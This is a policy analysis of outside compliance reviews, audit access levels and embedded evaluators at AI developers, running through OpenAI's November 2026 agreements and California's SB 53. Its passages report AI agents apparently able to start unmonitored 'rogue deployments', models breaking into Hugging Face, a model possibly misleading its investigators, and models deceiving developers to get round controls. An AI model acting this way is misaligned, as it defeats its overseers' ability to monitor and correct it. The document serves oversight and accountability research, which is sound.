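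Staff may also withhold information from a reviewer. Homewood and colleagues suggest anonymous surveys, private interviews, protection for people who report problems, and a clear explanation of what confidentiality agreements allow. They also suggest bonuses for compliance, although a bonus that depends on passing the review would give staff another reason to stay silent. The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI show how hard it can be to get staff to speak openly. Mikita Balesni, one of the dismissed researchers, wrote that former colleagues feared the company would search their personal phones for messages to outside parties (CNBC, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). If that fear is widespread, staff will tell a reviewer less, so she needs documents that do not depend on their willingness to speak.

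Fifth, many commitments are too vague to check. Homewood and colleagues warn that a review can become a box-ticking exercise when a commitment covers almost anything a company might do. A company can meet a commitment to "developing" safeguards with very little work, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that developers tend to make this kind of commitment rather than specify the safeguards in advance.

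Homewood and colleagues favour replacing optional wording with conditions. In 2025, for example, Anthropic wrote that it "may" ask outside experts for advice before making a final decision. It could instead have listed the circumstances in which it would have to ask. They also want reviewers to report every commitment that was too vague to check, so that the company can rewrite it.

### Five controls for a response plan

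Google DeepMind has committed to analysing the risk and applying a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. This commitment shows how much a reviewer could test. The controls below are illustrative and do not come from the company.

| Control | Evidence | What failure would look like |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Staff log every result that reaches an alert threshold within two working days | Raw evaluation results, compared with the log | A result that never entered the log |
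| 2. Staff write an analysis of the risk before anyone approves the plan | The document, its editing history and a list of the experts consulted | An analysis written after the approval |
| 3. A named person or committee approves the plan | A signed approval, minutes and an interview with the approver | Nobody can identify who approved it |
| 4. Every safeguard that the plan requires before release is working on release day | Release records, system logs and a demonstration | A filter that staff switched on a week after launch |
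| 5. Anyone who changes an alert threshold first records the reason and gets approval from outside the launch team | The history of the test's settings and the approval record | A new threshold with no explanation |

For the first control, the reviewer has to start with the raw results and look for each one in the log. If she starts with the log, she can confirm that its entries are genuine but won't find a result that somebody left out.

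Suppose Alder's developer has adopted the same controls. On Monday, staff run the test and Alder completes 14 break-ins, above the alert threshold of 12. On Wednesday, the launch team raises the threshold to 16 without recording a reason. On Friday, a staff member reviews the week's results, notes that 14 is below 16 and logs nothing. Nobody has falsified a score, but the settings history shows that the threshold was 12 when Alder took the test, so the developer has failed the first and fifth controls. The reviewer can establish this without knowing how the break-ins worked.

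The two-day limit in the first control and the independent approval in the fifth go beyond Google DeepMind's published text. Unless the company adopted them, a reviewer could recommend them but could not count their absence as a breach. The company could also pass the fourth control without the reviewer testing any safeguards, because a response plan need not delay the model that triggered it and so might require none before release. The reviewer should therefore report how many safeguards she tested.

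Some of Google DeepMind's terms, including "acceptable level", "distant" and "as needed", cannot be turned into controls. A reviewer can check that someone decided the risk was acceptable, but not whether it was acceptable. If the company had an internal definition, such as 200 hours of failed attempts by hired attackers, she could test against it and report that it existed. Otherwise, she should report that she could not determine whether the company had complied.

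Whoever writes the controls strongly influences the result. Homewood and colleagues would let the company write them or pay a firm to do so, which makes sense because staff know how the work is done. But a company could choose only controls it already meets. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own criteria instead of accepting the company's. As a reasonable compromise, the company could draft the controls and the reviewer could add to them, and her report would include both versions.

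Such controls could test a claim that Google DeepMind has already made. The company told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, that it had fully implemented everything version 3.1 of its framework required. The claim appears in its survey response for the Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI developers. It may be true, but the Institute published it as the company's own answer. The Institute also complained that developers' frameworks sometimes lack clear decision authority and "genuinely independent audits".

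### Four levels of assurance

Two reviewers can reach the same conclusion about a company from very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Their audits would go further than a compliance review, because auditors would check a company against regulations and industry best practice as well as its own policies.

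| Level | Access | What an auditor can establish | What she cannot establish | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Comparable to the best outside assessments today, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system | How well the company as a whole manages risk | A baseline for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company as well as in one system | That the company has not seriously deceived her | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
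| AAL-3 | Deeper access than is yet feasible | More of the company's systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | That serious deception is impossible | Early trials at the most advanced developers |
| AAL-4 | Deep enough to detect serious deception, which is not yet feasible | That the company has not deceived her in any way that matters | That nobody made a minor error | Trials after those of AAL-3 |

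An AAL-1 audit could show a bank whether Alder's safeguards resist attack, but probably not whether the committee met before approving them. To find that out, an auditor needs evidence about the company, such as governance records and staff interviews, so AAL-2 is the lowest level likely to be much use for checking a response procedure. An AAL-2 auditor could still miss forged minutes if the other records matched them.

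This limit is less serious because, to deceive an AAL-2 auditor about Alder, the developer might have to alter the test results, the settings history and the approval emails, and persuade several people to lie about them. A determined company could do that, but it is far riskier than writing a misleading blog post.

Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors list the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion would lapse when one of them stopped being true. If Alder's developer replaced its safety committee, for example, nobody could still rely on an audit of the old one. Auditors would periodically review slow-changing matters such as governance in depth, and would do an extra review after a new release or a serious incident.

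Several people worked on both this proposal and the one from Homewood and colleagues, so the agreement between the two is not independent support for either.

### What a clean review is worth

The value of a pass depends on how often companies that do not deserve one would get it. In the earlier example, outsiders who saw only that Alder's developer had released the model put the chance that it was strict at 39%. Suppose the developer now passes a compliance review. Suppose also that such reviews pass 95% of strict developers and 40% of lenient ones. All these figures are invented. Bayes' rule gives:

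P(strict | pass) = (0.39 × 0.95) / (0.39 × 0.95 + 0.61 × 0.40) ≈ 0.60

If a more demanding review passes only 10% of lenient developers, the result is:

P(strict | pass) = (0.39 × 0.95) / (0.39 × 0.95 + 0.61 × 0.10) ≈ 0.86

The first review gives outsiders only slightly more reason to think the developer is strict than to think it is lenient. The second would justify considerable trust. Both reviews treat strict developers the same way, so the difference in trust comes entirely from how many lenient ones they catch.

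A lenient developer might pass because the reviewer is careless or because the framework is vague. If the developer promised only to keep risk "acceptable", even an excellent reviewer might have to pass it. In the extreme case, where lenient developers pass 95% of the time too, a pass leaves the figure at 39%. A precise rule therefore makes a review more valuable, even if nobody outside the company reads the rule.

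A failed review would be much more informative. A fail would lower the chance that the developer is strict to about 5% under the weaker review and about 3% under the stronger one. A company that controls publication therefore has a strong reason to keep a fail private.

The developer could also hire a second reviewer and publish only the better result. If the two reviews were independent, a lenient developer with a 40% chance of passing each would pass at least one 64% of the time. Outsiders who knew that the developer might have done this should put the chance that it is strict at only about 50% after a pass. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors. It would be simpler for the developer to announce each review and name the reviewer before the review begins. Outsiders would then notice if no result appeared.

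### Checking a procedure that stays private

A developer can keep most of its response procedure confidential and still have it checked. The reviewer would write a detailed report for the board, with the evidence for each control and the names of the people involved. She would then write a public summary and state what she had left out.

For Alder's developer, the summary might state that the reviewer tested five controls on all eight results that reached an alert threshold in the past year. Three controls worked every time, and the other two failed once, when staff raised a threshold without giving a reason. The summary might also state that she saw everything she asked for except the test questions. A customer or regulator could use this information to decide what to ask next, while an attacker would learn nothing useful from it.

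The reviewer should write the summary, because the company might leave out the failures. Homewood and colleagues note that auditors often write such summaries in finance. The fuller report could go to government bodies and large customers under confidentiality agreements. Brundage and colleagues would give the unredacted version to the board, executives and sometimes regulators.

Anthropic has published unusually detailed rules on redactions, although they apply to its Risk Reports rather than to compliance reviews. It promises to acknowledge each redaction and aims to give a brief reason. When an outside reviewer examines a report, she sees nearly all the redacted text and publishes her view on whether the redactions were fair and whether any bear on her disagreements with the company. Readers therefore don't have to rely only on the company's judgment about what it removed.

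Anthropic has to arrange such a review only if its Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, or if a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits so much that readers could not judge the risk. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls the "highly capable" requirement "a very high bar". Anthropic may also commission reviews voluntarily, and it says it is working towards making them routine.

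The arrangement fails if the company can edit what the reviewer publishes. *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (Radar Digital, October 2026) relayed a Reuters report that both companies had tried to control what outside evaluators published. The companies said they were protecting confidential information, which is a legitimate aim. A reviewer can meet it by letting the company check a draft for secrets and factual errors, but she should be free to publish conclusions the company dislikes and to disclose any cut she disagreed with.

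Outsiders also need to know that the reviewer checked the procedure that applied at the time, not one the developer wrote afterwards. The developer could give her a dated copy before testing begins. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of the document, a short code computed from the text that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a word. The code would reveal nothing about the procedure, but the reviewer could later confirm that it matched the version she had read.

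### The reviews that Anthropic and G42 promised

Homewood and colleagues identified two developers that had committed to outside compliance reviews by May 2025: Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. Neither appears to have published a review.

Anthropic's current policy, in force since 8 July 2026, commits it to a third-party review "on approximately an annual basis" of whether it followed the policy's main procedural commitments. The review does not cover "substantive outcomes". The policy's record of changes up to that date includes no results from such a review, and no published report is known. A review may still have taken place, because Anthropic promised to commission reviews but did not promise to publish them. METR has reviewed several of the company's Risk Reports, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), but a reviewer of those reports mainly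 judges the company's reasoning about risk.

Anthropic has published the results of a check it carried out itself. In October 2024, Anthropic listed four ways in which it had fallen short of the first version of its policy:

- It had completed a round of evaluations three days late.
- It had replaced some of the specified tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which the wording may have required.
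- It had left some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities out of certain tests.
- It had not designed the tests in one area to establish the safety margin that the policy described.

The company deserves credit for disclosing all four, which it judged to pose minimal risk. A three-day delay hardly matters, but a test that fails to draw out a model's abilities can make a dangerous model look safe. An outside reviewer would have been useful mainly for a second opinion on the last two.

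Anthropic also responded to three of the four by changing the policy. For example, it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed testing. That may have been sensible, but it shows how a company can improve its compliance by relaxing its rules. Someone who read only clean compliance reviews would not notice this, so each review should list the changes to the policy since the last one.

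G42 published its framework on 6 February 2025 (Cabral, 2025, *Abu Dhabi’s G42 launches AI safety framework amid global concern over regulation*). In its press release, G42 promised internal governance audits, annual external reviews of its compliance and a transparency report. It also named the four members of the board that oversees compliance, including its general counsel and its chief responsible AI officer. A reviewer would therefore know whom to interview, which she could not learn from Google DeepMind's framework.

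G42's first annual review would have been due around February 2026. In its online summary of the framework, G42 promises annual transparency reports, but the summary mentions no completed audit, and no review appears to have been published. G42, like Anthropic, may have commissioned one privately. Either company could clear this up by publishing the date of a review and the reviewer's name, which is little more than the minimalist package requires.

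## What have outside reviewers been allowed to see and publish?

Outsiders do more inside AI companies than review compliance. In 2026 they tested unreleased models, read internal records and interviewed staff. How much this work helps someone relying on a response procedure depends on who set the scope, what the reviewers saw, who could remove material from their report and who paid. It also depends on whether they examined the company's decisions or only its models.

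For example, Alder's developer could invite outsiders to repeat its test, and they might confirm that the model completes 14 of 20 simulated break-ins. A customer would then have good reason to trust the score, but would learn nothing about the committee that approved the launch.

### Three levels of access

Outsiders who test models for dangerous capabilities often have little time and limited access. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels, AL1 to AL3, to describe the access these evaluators receive. These levels differ from the AI Assurance Levels described earlier, which grade how much confidence an audit's findings deserve.

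| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: evaluators send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Minimal, such as a list of safeguards and yes-or-no statements about the company's own tests | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: they also see some of the model's internal calculations and can train it further on their own data | Substantial, such as how the company ran its tests and how well its filters perform | A significant jump in capabilities |
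| AL3 | White-box: they see all the internal calculations and have more freedom to retrain the model | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports | A step-change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the results |

A black-box evaluator who asks Alder for help with an attack and gets a poor answer may not know whether the model lacks the skill or its safety training has suppressed it. With grey-box access, she could train the model on her own examples and see whether a hidden ability appears. But deeper access lets a careless or dishonest evaluator do more damage, since someone who sees enough of a model's internal numbers may work out its design. Charnock and colleagues suggest precautions such as testing on the company's premises and accounts that expire automatically.

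Evaluators also need time. A European code of practice suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious problems, because they cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. But during a longer evaluation, the developer may keep changing the model, so the version it releases may differ from the one the evaluators tested.

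The UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but could not verify the final version. A customer who heard only that a government institute had tested the safeguards might wrongly assume that it had approved the ones in the released product.

None of the three access levels covers a company's decisions. At AL3, an evaluator could read the full internal report on Alder, including the score of 14 and the alert threshold of 12, but would have no right to see the committee's minutes or the approval for the launch. That is not a fault in the scheme, which is meant for testing models, but it means a developer could truthfully claim to offer the deepest level of access while showing nobody how it makes decisions.

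### METR's report on four companies

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk from AI agents that their own staff were using. Evaluators usually test one model shortly before its release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) instead assessed the companies over a fixed month, from 16 February to 16 March, so it could include models that had not been released to customers.

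Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to unedited records of their reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI, and how quickly capabilities were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which non-public details METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report.

METR wanted to know whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

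None of the four participating companies had the right to approve the public report, whereas some of METR's earlier agreements had required it to submit reports for approval. METR sent the companies a draft one week before publication as a courtesy, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. The published conclusion must have been unwelcome to all four companies, which is some evidence that METR was independent.

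But METR also wrote that it had not designed the pilot "to provide robust accountability". It explained that any company could make what METR calls a silent exit, which means leaving without public notice, for any reason, at any point before the company approved the use of its non-public information.

Letting developers withdraw silently can make an industry look safer than it is. In an invented example, 100 developers go through an assessment like this and 30 have a serious problem. Only 15 developers withdraw, all of them from those 30, after seeing their private reports. The public report then covers 85 developers, and about 18% of them have a serious problem, compared with 30% of the original group. Readers cannot correct for the withdrawals because they do not know how many developers took part at the start. METR names four participants, and an outsider cannot tell whether a fifth began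 and withdrew.

The bias arises because companies can withdraw after they learn the results. METR could remove most of it by naming the participants before the tests begin. Some companies might then refuse to take part, which is presumably why METR let them withdraw, but outsiders could at least ask them why they refused.

The option to withdraw may affect a report even if no company uses it, because it gives reviewers a reason not to provoke the company. METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with developers influenced the pilot's design and smaller judgements during it. METR objected to redactions only when it had fairly strong grounds. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

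Dropping a weak claim is good practice, although it introduces a bias if flattering claims do not have to meet the same standard. Avoiding comparisons has a clearer drawback, because an investor or customer choosing between the four companies would want to know which monitored its agents worst, and METR deliberately made that hard to work out.

Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some details that supported its main claims were removed without a note. METR's assurance that nothing else important to those conclusions is missing should satisfy a reader who wants its overall opinion, but it is less useful to someone checking a response procedure. That reader might need to know who approved an internal deployment, even if the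 name makes no difference to METR's view of rogue agents.

### Reviewing a company's own argument

A developer can also ask outsiders to criticise an argument it has already written. At Anthropic's request, METR (2026) reviewed one section of the company's February 2026 Risk Report, on the danger of models automating research and development. The section covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models.

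METR published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix explaining how it had worked and how the two differed. The updated review accounted for changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to its public report. If anything else in the final text materially affected its opinion, METR would publish another update. Because both reviews are public, outsiders can see how METR's assessment changed in light of Anthropic's expected revisions.

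However, the company decides what such a review covers when it writes the argument. If Alder's developer argued that its safeguards made a release acceptable, a reviewer could find a flaw in the reasoning. But she would be less likely to discover that the committee had approved the launch before anyone wrote the argument, unless the developer also gave her the dates.

### The Hugging Face investigation

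OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research to investigate after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

OpenAI chose the period the outside reviewers could investigate, 26 June to 13 July. That period was longer than the one Fortune reported, but almost all the records the reviewers saw dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI and the reviewers agreed on seven questions. Six closely followed a list METR had already published for such investigations, and OpenAI requested the seventh, about whether the test's design had contributed to the behaviour.

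All seven questions were about the models: which ones took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why. The agreed period included 27 June, when on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the evaluation, but none of the questions covered who had made that decision or what they knew. Wijk and colleagues also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and had no mandate to confirm its claims. The investigation therefore gives outsiders almost no independent evidence of how the company behaved, although it does provide such evidence about the models.

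Within these limits, access improved as the work went on. The researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but ended up spending six, over three visits. They started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out gaps, OpenAI ran a broader search and supplied nearly 1,200, some of which they already had, bringing the total to about 1,300. If they had published after the second visit, they would have relied on less than a quarter of these records. OpenAI could have held them to two days, and inviting them back made the report much stronger.

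Wijk and colleagues also spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers. They could request more data but could not search the company's systems themselves or question the main model involved. OpenAI told them it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers could not use it either.

Wijk and colleagues had far more material than three people could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the OpenAI models that had taken part in the incident. The agents made mistakes that sometimes went unnoticed for a while, and the reviewers could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them. A reviewer checking a single release decision would have a much easier task, because one person could read a few dozen emails and a set of minutes without an AI system.

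OpenAI let the researchers describe the general scope and terms of their work, and could redact any other non-public information. It limited them to 30 word-for-word extracts from the models' reasoning, although their private report contained more than 100. They paraphrased some of the rest. They also changed the public report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from the company. They stood by their conclusions and wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to them. But they knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after an incident, and this affected their decisions about drafting and redaction.

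METR took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the evidence. According to its *Featured Research* page, METR accepts no compensation for assessing risks, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens (units of model use). Free model use for examining a company's own data gives METR little reason to write a favourable report. METR depends on these companies mainly because it needs their permission to do this work.

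### A test of OpenAI's monitoring

METR and Redwood had already begun a separate exercise at OpenAI, testing how the company monitors its own AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each organisation sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but they had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building.

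Outside reviewers found several new weaknesses in the monitoring and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. The public received only a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the reviewers were not free to disclose any redactions.

Security is a good reason to keep the full report private, but not to hide that something was redacted. A note that the company had removed two paragraphs would let readers know the summary was incomplete without helping anyone get past a monitor. METR and Redwood expect greater transparency in future evaluations.

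OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it actually uses, but the reviewers did not verify this. As with GPT-5.5, they had examined an earlier version, so the public has only the developer's word about the current one. Alder's developer could have its fixes checked by bringing the same reviewer back for a day to retry the attacks that had worked.

### From pledges to contracts

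In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to go further by hosting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer for a period with access to its systems and staff. Dario Amodei made the commitment for Anthropic on 12 September. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same and give the evaluators "employee-like access".

An employee of Alder's developer might see the launch team's messages about the score of 14, or hear from a colleague that the committee never discussed it. An embedded evaluator with the same access could check a response procedure while staff were using it. In the earlier engagements at OpenAI, outsiders saw much of the technical evidence but few of the decisions.

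According to Reuters, Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence".

Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. If that group earns money by persuading companies to use Claude, a damaging report on Anthropic could reduce Accenture's sales. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report, so independence and transparency are critical.

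Accenture has one advantage over METR, because a large consulting firm can survive without access to Anthropic's models. But its commercial ties give it a different reason to soften its criticism. Anthropic announced the appointment while it was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report it, so the terms that would show how independent Accenture could be were not yet settled.

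Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One of the people said the proposed precautions included having employees watch evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

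The first precaution would make it hard to ask a member of staff whether her manager had ignored a test result. The second seems reasonable for individuals, but it could be a burden if it applied to whole organisations, because few have the necessary skills.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the description did not fit all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and would decide what to publish. With new firms, Anthropic reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while they established a working relationship. If Faculty, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, counts as a new firm, it would need Anthropic's approval to publish, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's words.

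OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. The test of its monitoring that summer did not follow this practice, since METR and Redwood could not disclose the redactions. OpenAI may have changed its terms since then or treated the test as an exception.

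Another person familiar with past dealings with the companies told Reuters that information the companies regard as trade secrets can overlap with the evidence needed to judge a model's risk. Reviewers and developers could therefore still disagree about what to remove under a rule that allows redaction only for confidentiality. For example, a log from Alder's developer might show both how a monitor works and that staff ignored its warning for three days. The reviewer should be able to report the three-day delay even if the developer removes everything about the monitor.

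Evaluators had tried to settle such questions in advance. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, signed a letter calling for evaluators to have, at a minimum, control of their own findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. No agreed standard requires a developer to accept these conditions, and the developer can choose another evaluator if one insists on them.

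### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four research organisations for the first phase of its embedded assessments. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the announcements at length in his newsletter, thezvi.

- Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
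- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning to date, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. Within that run, it will set its own priorities. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on the two sides agreeing its scope.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of the alignment evaluations that OpenAI runs after training, which test whether models behave as intended.
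- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of them.

Goodfire's work probably comes closest to the white-box access of AL3, so the assessor with the deepest view of the models may have the least responsibility to inform outsiders. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's task looks much like contract work for OpenAI. He also mentions a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Turning down that much money suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it does not change who will read most of its findings.

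Apollo's terms show most clearly how the arrangement might work. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo will see relevant code, training data and records from reinforcement learning, and can query versions of models saved partway through training. Its access covers only the claims, models and periods the two sides have agreed on. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

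Apollo will publish two reports, including the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential material, even evidence that supports a conclusion, but may not do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. This is a clear improvement on the summer test of OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce's terms are stricter in one respect, because it cannot publicly share results about models used only inside OpenAI.

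OpenAI also decides which employees Apollo can interview, though Apollo may suggest names. If someone not on the approved list approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Suppose 20 people at Alder's developer know how the launch decision was made, and four of them objected to it. A reviewer who picked five of the 20 at random would have about a 72% chance of meeting at least one objector. If the developer picked the five, it could reduce that chance to zero without lying. It might equally choose the best-informed people, including all four objectors, but a reader of the final report could not tell which it had done. The reviewer could help by publishing how many people she asked to meet and how many of them the developer refused.

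The terms also let Apollo publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

This rule has a sensible purpose, because employees can be mistaken and a company should have a chance to correct a rumour before it appears in a public report. But suppose Alder's tester tells a reviewer that the committee never discussed her score. If the developer declines to attest to this and the reviewer finds no document that proves it, readers would learn that the developer had refused to confirm something, but perhaps not what it was.

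A request for confirmation might also reveal who had talked, especially if the developer had approved only a few people for interview. Two of the researchers dismissed in October linked the dismissals to their contact with outside assessors, so other employees may give reviewers only safe answers.

### Whether anyone will check OpenAI's decisions

Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but objected that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He is right, judging by the published terms for the first phase. For instance, METR could discover that a training run produced misaligned behaviour without learning whether staff had reported it to the Safety Advisory Group.

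METR had wanted a broader assessment than the one it carried out. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites a proposal METR published in October, under which evaluators would ideally have roughly the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive" than METR's proposal. According to Mowshowitz, METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, which would have let it examine the company's own conduct more directly.

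Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Such messages help reviewers check a decision because people write them at the time, before they know how it will turn out. A reviewer who has only interviews and finished documents will mostly learn how staff explain the decision afterwards.

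Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, called Altman's promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week he saw outside assessors negotiating for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment. Both men are in dispute with OpenAI and may not be neutral, but the published terms support their main point, since an employee would not normally need permission to speak to a colleague.

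OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors and share what it learns. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and ask for official statements about things they have heard informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was giving "deep access" to the tools and models most important for checking its main safety claims.

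OpenAI also has a case for concentrating on models. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessment as a way to validate claims about capabilities and safeguards and to guard against blind spots. In the November announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company wrote that the new access would help assessors "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". It added that the programme supports its commitments under the White House accord on AI safety.

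This is a good defence of the four assessments. If Transluce discovers that OpenAI's alignment evaluations miss a serious kind of misbehaviour, it may prevent more harm than an auditor who finds that a committee met two days late. The evaluations also supply evidence for release decisions, and a committee that follows its rules perfectly will still make bad decisions if that evidence is wrong. Nathan Calvin, a critic quoted by Mowshowitz, considers the agreements a reasonable first step towards broader ones. But Altman promised access like an employee's, and OpenAI has explained why a narrower programme is useful but not yet what happened to that promise.

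OpenAI and Transluce "share the intent" to conduct a second assessment in early 2027, lasting about eight weeks. Transluce would see more models than in the first, examine the alignment evaluations in more depth and receive "information on how evaluation results inform model release decisions".

OpenAI could provide that information in a presentation explaining that the Safety Advisory Group considers alignment results before each release. Or it could give Transluce dated copies of the reports the group received for a particular model, the group's recommendation and the final approval. Transluce could describe OpenAI's procedure from the presentation alone, but it would need the records to find out whether anyone had followed it.

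Transluce would also learn more if it could choose which decisions to examine and include models that OpenAI held back, such as GPT-6.1 Astra. If the current ban on publishing results about internal-only models still applied in 2027, Transluce might have to leave those cases out of its public report, and readers would then learn only how OpenAI approves models.

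## What does the law make developers disclose, and who can check it?

Every outside reviewer who worked inside an AI company in 2026 saw only what that company agreed to show, but a law can compel disclosure. California and the European Union already have laws that cover the largest developers. Both expect these developers to have a safety framework, but neither makes them publish a complete response procedure.

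### California's SB 53

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to write, publish and implement a framework. A large frontier developer is, broadly, a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue that has trained a model using a very large amount of computing power.

The state lets the company write its own rules. An analysis for the California Legislature called this a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds and assesses models against them, how it applies safeguards, and how it reviews the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. It must also describe how the company uses outside assessors, how it responds to serious incidents, and which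 "internal governance practices" ensure that staff carry all this out.

These topics cover much of a response procedure, but a company can describe them in very general terms. Alder's developer could write that its governance team reviews test results against its thresholds before each release. It would not have to reveal that the alert threshold was 12, who was on the team or how long the team had to decide.

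When the company releases a new model, it must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. If it removes anything to protect trade secrets or security, it must keep the full version for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of material it removed and why.

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. The office might therefore learn something about Alder before the launch, but the developer would write the summary, and SB 53 gives the office no power to inspect the underlying records.

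The company must also report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Alder's score would not count, because a test result is not an incident. Even an escape from a test environment may fall outside the definition, because a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. If a model deceives its developer to get round controls, that counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

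Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, by suing for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Customers, investors and employees who believe a developer ignored its framework cannot sue under SB 53, although the law protects some employees who report such concerns.

### What the European Commission can see

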